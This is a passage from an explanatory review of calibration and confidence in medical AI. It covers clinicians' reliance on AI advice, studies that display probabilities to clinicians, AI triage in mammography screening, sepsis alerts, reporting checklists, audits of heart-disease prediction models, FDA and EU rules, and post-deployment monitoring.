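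For questions like these, supplying the rule works better than abstaining. When Epstein added the text of the relevant rule to the question, 86% of the failures disappeared. A separate problem was that 82% of the models' answers to five questions made a recommendation where the guideline deliberately makes none. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the answer key alone, and no other clinician has reviewed it yet.

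*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports how many errors a confidence threshold removes and how much work it leaves for people. Its model judges from reports of clinical trials whether a treatment changed an outcome. It gave 1,218 answers, of which 89 (7.3%) were wrong. Passing the least confident fifth to a person left 25 errors among the other 975 answers, or 2.6%. That person would have had to check 243 answers, of which 64 were wrong and 179 were right. The most confident 35% contained no errors, but a hospital that accepted only those would have had to handle nearly two-thirds of the questions itself. A separate rule, trained to choose which answers to pass on, did no better than the model's own probabilities.

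## What clinicians do with a model's confidence

Chenyang Lu, whose laboratory developed CURA, points to studies in which clinicians working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. Sometimes they followed it when it was wrong or overruled it when it was right. Miller reports that Lu thinks calibrated confidence could help greatly. A doctor who sees 95% confidence would accept the answer, and one who sees 55% would look again. But a calibration plot can't show whether doctors behave this way.

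### Too much reliance and too little

Clinicians show *appropriate reliance* when they follow a model that is right and ignore it when it is wrong. This is a property of the user, unlike calibration, which is a property of the model. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, from 2025, measures it by comparing dermatologists' answers before and after AI advice. When the dermatologists had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569), so the advice led them to abandon 82 correct answers.

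Other doctors rely on AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training may not prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* covers a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who got ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned worse than those who got correct suggestions.

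### Advice with and without a probability

Few studies have tested whether showing clinicians a probability helps them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI was highly certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

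*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 257 medical students in China. Each student worked through 15 cases. In each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Students were paid according to a version of the Brier score, so honest estimates earned the most. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw the top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also got an explanation. Accuracy in the table is the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

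| Advice | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy overall | Over-reliance on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% | 75.8% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% | 77.0% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% | 76.2% |

Without explanations, showing students the AI's probabilities made no difference overall. Students who saw them did about eight points better when the AI was wrong but three points worse when it was right, and it was right almost three times as often as it was wrong. Part of the gain on cases the AI got wrong may come from the second drug, which was sometimes the correct one.

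Khanna and colleagues conclude that combining probabilities with explanations backfires, because explanations lowered students' scores on wrong advice by 6.6 points when the advice included probabilities and by 3.1 points when it did not. But students who saw both still scored higher on wrong advice than those who saw one drug with an explanation (11.6% against 7.3%). The explanations did remove nearly all of the difference in over-reliance between students who saw probabilities and those who saw one drug.

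That last measure counts a student as over-relying if the change in their estimates implies that the AI is more than 73% accurate. For example, a student who gives a drug 30% before the advice and 85% afterwards has treated the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, but its formula gives 77%.) The measure favours the display with probabilities, because a student with no opinion who copies a displayed 70% is just under the limit, while one who copies a bare recommendation is far over it. The paper's tables also give different figures for how often the AI was wrong, with 1,028 decisions in one and 1,156 in another.

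The probabilities came from GPT-4o, and language models' stated confidence is often badly calibrated. The experiment therefore tests whether showing a probability helps, which is a weaker test than one that uses calibrated probabilities.

In a smaller study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 practising clinicians, mostly radiologists, judged breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Compared with advice that had no confidence score, scores below 90% were associated with less trust, less agreement and slower diagnosis. Scores of 90% or more were associated with a 1.5 percentage point drop in accuracy. They were also associated with a small increase in trust that could be due to chance (p = 0.169), although the abstract says high scores "substantially increased trust".

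The scores may not have caused these effects. Everyone went through the displays in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. Images with low confidence scores are also likely to be harder for people, who would take longer on them whatever score they saw.

Some studies report more trust as a success. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing them the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. The increase in trust is an improvement only if the outlines were accurate enough to justify it. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure clinicians' trust, actions and accuracy together, to see whether clinicians trust the AI more where it performs better.

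A confidence score can also mislead by itself. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw an AI's labels for blood cells along with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses. But the researchers had deliberately included wrong labels with low uncertainty, and no expert judged the cells without scores, so the result doesn't show whether the scores made the experts' judgments better or worse.

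In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence* (2024), endoscopists diagnosed 60 colorectal polyps, first alone and then with an AI prediction, shown either by itself or with a calibrated confidence score from 0 to 100. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, reports that seeing the predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 69.3% to 76.6%, and that doctors' use of them depended on how the confidence was presented. The rise in accuracy is evidence that the predictions help, but it doesn't show how much the calibrated score adds.

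### Why a good probability can be hard to use

A doctor who sees a calibrated probability still has to combine it with what they already know. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a white patch on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by nine, raising the chance to 50%. An AI model analyses the same X-ray and also gives 50%. If its estimate rests on the same patch, the chance is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the model's estimate as new evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%. Geneticists make the same mistake when they count a predictor's score and a variant's location as separate evidence.

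Radiologists seem to have trouble using an AI's confidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which professional radiologists received an AI's probabilities and did no better on average. They gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed radiologists' data and found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy benefited more from AI.

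Prediction sets are even harder to use. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use one is not well defined. A set containing "common mole" and "melanoma" does not give the probability of melanoma, so a doctor can't compare that probability with the threshold for taking a biopsy.

An AI's risk estimate can also change what doctors recommend without changing how they categorise an image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 simulation in which trainee radiologists sorted breast images into standard risk categories and recommended what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong, the trainees followed it to a wrong recommendation in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, and these errors would not have shown up if the study had scored only the categories.

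Working with a model can help doctors match their confidence to their accuracy, even if the model's own confidence is poorly calibrated. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists with AI support were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, although the AI working alone rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for every answer it got wrong.

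### A score that decides who reads the scan

A clinic can also use a risk score to organise its work, so that the benefit depends less on how each doctor interprets a number. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

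*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
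|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

False alarms were equally common in the two groups, at about 15 per 1,000 women without cancer. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, which implies that about 12% of mammograms got a second reading.

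The 12% drop in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it only just did.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. Cancers found between screenings count as missed. If the AI group had had as many of these as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Others would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them earlier may help those women, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

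MASAI shows that a risk score can direct radiologists' time without an evident loss of safety. The trial can't separate the effect of the reading rule from the effect of the AI's help with suspicious areas. The rule resembles selective prediction, except that a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

The trial's results don't show whether the scores are calibrated, because the rule depends only on which mammograms get the top score. A score of 10 does not mean a 100% chance of cancer, or any other fixed probability. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a 2023 study of a sample with extra cancer cases, 80% of the 1,254 cancers had a score of 10 and 2% had a score of 1. The meaning of a 10 can also change between software versions. In a later Norwegian comparison, the version used in MASAI gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave a 10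 to 93.5%. A clinic that updates its software therefore needs to check how many mammograms will get a second reading and how many mammograms with cancer will not get one.

### Sepsis alerts and patient outcomes

A sepsis alert also prompts staff to act on a risk score. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares children's care at two emergency departments before and after they started using such an alert. When a child's score passed the threshold, the software interrupted the nurse, and the staff met to discuss whether the child had sepsis. The death rates are calculated from the published counts.

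| | Before the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Children with sepsis | 741 | 1,114 |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days, among children with sepsis | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| The same deaths per 10,000 visits | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Children with sepsis also got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, and the last row suggests that it may not reflect better treatment. Deaths per visit barely changed, while staff recorded sepsis more often after the alert began. If the additional cases were milder, the death rate among children with sepsis would fall even if treatment had not improved.

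This problem could also affect the comparisons in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024). The paper pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, though no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. This association is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the difference in mortality the alerts caused.

An alert also has to arrive early enough to change treatment, and better calibration would not make a late alert come sooner. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The first version of Epic's model gave a median warning of 0 minutes, so at least half of the measured alerts came no earlier than the onset of sepsis.

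Researchers have measured how risk scores affect patient outcomes mainly where the score triggers a fixed step, such as a second reading or an alert. Of this evidence, only the mammography results come from a large randomised trial. When researchers have tested displayed probabilities, they have mostly measured doctors' judgments on prepared cases. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics. *Impact of CADx on Endoscopists' Histologic Characterization of Diminutive Colorectal Polyps*, a registered trial from Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, will compare AI advice with and without a displayed probability during colonoscopies, but it has not yet begun enrolling.

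## What journals and regulators require, and what studies report

Methodologists now largely agree on what a study of a medical prediction model should report, including calibration, but most studies of heart-disease models still leave calibration out. Regulators want evidence that a product is safe and does what its maker claims, which is not quite the same as asking for correct probabilities.

### The core set and three checklists

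*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* recommends four results as essential in any validation of a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome:

- the AUROC, for ranking
- a calibration plot, for the probabilities
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of decision value
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for people with and without the outcome

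The last of these, the least familiar, shows how far apart the two groups are and where most patients fall on the risk scale. If nearly everyone's predicted risk is well below the decision threshold, for example, the model will rarely change what a doctor does.

*Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends checking calibration both overall and near the thresholds doctors use. It describes calibration as more robust and transportable than measures such as accuracy. This seems to conflict with the ADNEX results, in which the model still ranked new patients well but gave probabilities that were too low.

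These four results are few compared with the number of metrics available. ROADMAP, a catalogue for medical AI, contains 207 performance metrics, according to *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation*, a news report from June 2026. The catalogue gives each metric a machine-readable definition and links it to one or more of 18 criteria, including calibration and model drift. This helps people comparing products use each metric in the same sense, but it doesn't tell them which metrics to ask for.

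Three checklists cover different stages of a model's life.

| Checklist | Used for | Calibration | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Writing up a study | Name the measures used; describe any recalibration | Confidence intervals for performance |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging a study | Was performance evaluated appropriately, for example by calibration? | Was the sample large enough? |
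| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting a model's first use in live care | No item | No item; covers safety and how people use the output |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report. They should name every measure and plot they used, such as those for discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. They should also say whether the model outputs probabilities or classes, and explain how they chose any threshold. But Collins and colleagues say that the checklist doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. A team that measured only AUROC could satisfy the item on measures by reporting that.

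The confidence intervals in TRIPOD+AI describe how precisely a study measured the model's performance. None of the 27 items covers the uncertainty in an individual patient's estimated risk, although Riley and colleagues want every model to indicate it.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, because its users have to rate a study's risk of bias. It has 34 questions, 16 about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was tested. One is whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, "for example, calibration, discrimination, and net benefit", and a "no" counts towards a rating of high risk of bias. Another is whether developers who used special methods for rare outcomes recalibrated the model afterwards. Class weighting is one of those methods, and the inflated risks in the CURA experiments suggest why the question is included.

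DECIDE-AI covers the stage when clinicians first use a system on real patients. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, recommends that radiotherapy studies document from this stage how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice, before the model's accuracy is established. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the group behind DECIDE-AI considered an item on users' trust but dropped it because there is no accepted way to measure trust in a clinical AI. The group also left out interpretability, reasoning that a system can be clinically valuable without it.

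The checklists are binding only if someone, such as a journal, enforces them. Moons and colleagues propose that journal editors "recommend or mandate" PROBAST+AI, but researchers can ignore a recommendation. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) at least provides a scoring system, so that researchers can compare the completeness of model reporting across fields.

### What heart-disease studies report

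*Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (Ganeshan and Magesh, 2026) reviewed 69 studies and found that only 31 (45%) reported any calibration measure. Even this count is probably too high, because the review accepts the Hosmer–Lemeshow test as evidence of good calibration. Its evaluation of models is also not careful in general. It reports an AUROC of 0.90 for its preferred model in one table and 0.997 in another.

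*Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction* (Liu, Arena and colleagues, September 2026) is a stricter audit of models that predict heart attacks, strokes and other results of clogged arteries. The team searched five databases for studies published between January 2020 and March 2026 and found 11,028 records after removing duplicates. Software discarded most of these by keyword. Further filtering and full-text review left 101 papers. Two people independently checked one model from each paper for five kinds of evidence.

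| Evidence | Models without it, of 101 |
|---|---|
| Code, coefficients, a calculator or anything else that lets others run the model | 91 |
| A test on patients from another place or period | 83 |
| An interpretable calibration measure | 59 |
| Net benefit or a similar assessment | 50 |
| A defined prediction period, such as ten years | 40 |

A Hosmer–Lemeshow test or a Brier score alone did not count as evidence of calibration. Evidence of decision value was available for 51 models and evidence of calibration for only 42, so at least nine models had evidence of decision value but none of calibration.

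The team also defined a minimum standard for a model that might be ready for the clinic: external validation, evidence of decision value, and no more than one of the five gaps. Seven of the 101 models met it, four of them with one gap. The standard does not guarantee calibration, because calibration can be the one item missing.

Studies reporting a higher AUROC were not noticeably more thorough. The median AUROC was 0.79, and the correlation between a model's AUROC (or the equivalent for survival data) and its number of gaps was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models with the highest AUROCs were about as likely as the rest to have four or five gaps.

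The audit has some weaknesses. Studies may have taken steps that their papers don't mention. The count for decision value is also uncertain, because the audit's text requires net benefit or its equivalent, while a table suggests that a comparison with an established risk score was enough. The results probably make the field look better than it is, because the team excluded 25 papers that gave too little information to assess and chose the best-validated model when a paper had several. "AI" is also a loose label here, since about half of the models used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, usually with some machine learning added. Only seven used deep learning or combined several types of data in one network.

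These omissions matter especially for heart disease, because doctors prescribe preventive drugs to people above a risk threshold. In the British comparison described earlier, one model would have selected almost twice as many men for treatment as another with nearly the same AUROC. If a paper doesn't report a calibration measure, readers can't tell which kind of model it describes.

### Why calibration is still missing

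Lack of guidance is not the reason. The first TRIPOD checklist came out in 2015, and PROBAST followed in 2019.

Cabitza and colleagues blame a culture in which researchers build models to publish them. Building a model has become easy because off-the-shelf software and public datasets are readily available. Collins and colleagues cite at least 731 studies of prediction models for covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic. Testing a model elsewhere takes longer because researchers have to obtain another hospital's records and match its definitions. A useful calibration plot also needs a large sample, while researchers can calculate an AUROC from almost any sample, although the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small.

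The gaps the audit found tended to occur together. Papers that gave others no way to run the model also tended to lack external validation and calibration. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that many teams never planned the steps after developing a model, rather than just forgetting to report one figure. Papers that used imaging data or deep learning did not clearly have fewer gaps, though there were too few deep-learning models to say much about them.

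Researchers also have little incentive to check calibration. A calibration plot often looks fine on data like the training data, which adds nothing to the paper's appeal, but it often looks bad on data from another hospital. A team that can publish with an AUROC of 0.83 and no plot takes a risk by adding one. Cabitza and colleagues therefore want leading journals to refuse papers without external validation on a large independent dataset and a transparent report of calibration and uncertainty. This would change the incentive, which another checklist can't do, but it would also shut out small groups with no access to a second hospital's data. Journals could still publish those groups' models if they labeled them as unvalidated and didn't allow claims about clinical use.

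### What regulators ask for

Most published models never reach a regulator, and Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in health care as largely unregulated. For those that do, these are the main American and European rules:

| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for AI in drug development | Draft from January 2025; not binding | Evidence that the output is credible for a stated use |
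| US guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final since December 2024; not binding | Limits and tests for each change, set in advance |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | In force; binding | Clinical evidence and follow-up in proportion to risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law since 2024; duties for medical devices do not apply yet | A suitable level of accuracy, stated in the instructions |

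The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, set out the American framework in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The agency drew on its experience with more than 500 drug submissions that had used AI since 2016. In July 2026 the US health department's index of guidance still listed the document as a draft. A final version would not be legally binding either, because this kind of guidance only sets out the agency's thinking.

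Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) describes the framework as a seven-step way to establish that an output is credible for a specific "context of use". A company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

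Suppose a trial drug has a rare but dangerous side effect, and the company wants to send participants home after a dose if a model puts their risk below 1%. If nothing else informs that decision, the model risk is high, and the company would need to show that about 1 in 100 participants with a predicted risk of 1% actually have the side effect. If a model only flags damaged tablets for an inspector to check, counting the tablets it misses or wrongly flags might be enough. The framework has no fixed list of required measures, so companies need to show calibrated confidence only where the use depends on it. That seems right in principle, but it means that what gets measured depends heavily on the company's plan and the reviewer who reads it.

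The framework also leaves out much of the biology discussed in earlier sections. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the framework covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the period after approval, but not drug discovery. A company can therefore choose candidate molecules with an overconfident structure predictor or virtual cell model without having to justify the model's confidence scores. The company would bear most of the loss from a wrong choice at that stage, since a poor candidate should fail in later tests.

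The FDA clears most AI device software on evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what applications for such software should contain. Its final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* covers software that will change after it goes on sale. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026), the manufacturer must specify which parts of the model may change, how it will test each kind of change, and how the plan connects to monitoring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Recalibration is an obvious change to include in such a plan.

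In the European Union, medical software falls under the Medical Devices Regulation, which already applies. Manufacturers must evaluate the product clinically, manage its risks and keep collecting evidence once it is on the market. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need outside certification. According to Ardic and Dinc, these duties include risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency and human oversight. They were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has since proposed a later date.

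Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and requires the instructions for use to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. It doesn't mention calibration. A manufacturer could include a calibration measure among its metrics, but declaring only sensitivity and specificity would seem to satisfy the wording.

Ardic and Dinc are more optimistic and list calibration among the requirements on which American, European and British regulators converge. However, the sources they cite for its importance are research papers, not regulators' documents. A regulator may ask for evidence of calibration under a manufacturer's general duty to show that its product is safe and works. A manufacturer whose software displays a risk of, say, 20% should expect to be asked whether that figure is calibrated, but the general rules don't guarantee that a regulator will ask.

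### Monitoring after deployment

A model that was well calibrated at approval can drift as patients, treatments and equipment change. For heart devices, Ardic and Dinc point to new CT scanners and image-processing settings, different ECG recorders, and differences in how operators perform ultrasound scans. A single headline figure can stay steady while other aspects of performance get worse. Ardic and Dinc recommend tracking a few measures of discrimination, calibration and performance at the decision threshold, both overall and in relevant patient groups.

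The simplest check on calibration is the ratio of observed to expected events. Suppose a hospital uses a model on 1,000 patients every three months, each with a predicted risk of 10%. If the model is well calibrated, the hospital should see about 100 events per quarter, with the count falling between about 81 and 119 in 95% of quarters. If 130 events occur, the ratio is 1.30 and staff should investigate. At a hospital with 100 such patients, 13 events would give the same ratio but would be within the range expected from chance, about 4 to 16. Small hospitals therefore have to wait longer or pool their data, and the same applies to small patient groups within a large hospital.

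Outcomes also take time to observe. A surgeon knows within weeks whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, but nobody can fully check a ten-year heart risk for ten years. In the meantime, a hospital can monitor the inputs and the predicted risks. If the average prediction rises from 10% to 15% in a month, either the patients have changed or something has gone wrong with the data. Monitoring gives an early warning of such changes, but it can't show whether the new predictions are right.

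When a check fails, staff need to find out whether treatment has changed before deciding whether to recalibrate, because fewer events than predicted may mean that preventive treatment is working. They also need to know which software version produced each prediction, because the same score can mean something different after an update, as the Norwegian mammography data showed.

In Europe, the Medical Devices Regulation makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products. Once the AI Act's device rules apply, hospitals will also have to monitor high-risk systems according to the manufacturer's instructions and report risks they find. But the manufacturer often can't see patients' outcomes, and the hospital often can't change the model, so neither can both detect and correct drift alone.

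Ardic and Dinc suggest that the two agree on the division of work before the model goes live. The hospital would first test the software on its own patients and equipment. Each measure would have a limit and a planned response, and a chart would name who must act and who must be told. Nobody has validated these templates yet, and the detailed version takes staff time that many hospitals don't have. A hospital that can manage only one calibration check could start with the observed-to-expected ratio, as long as somebody has the authority to switch the model off.
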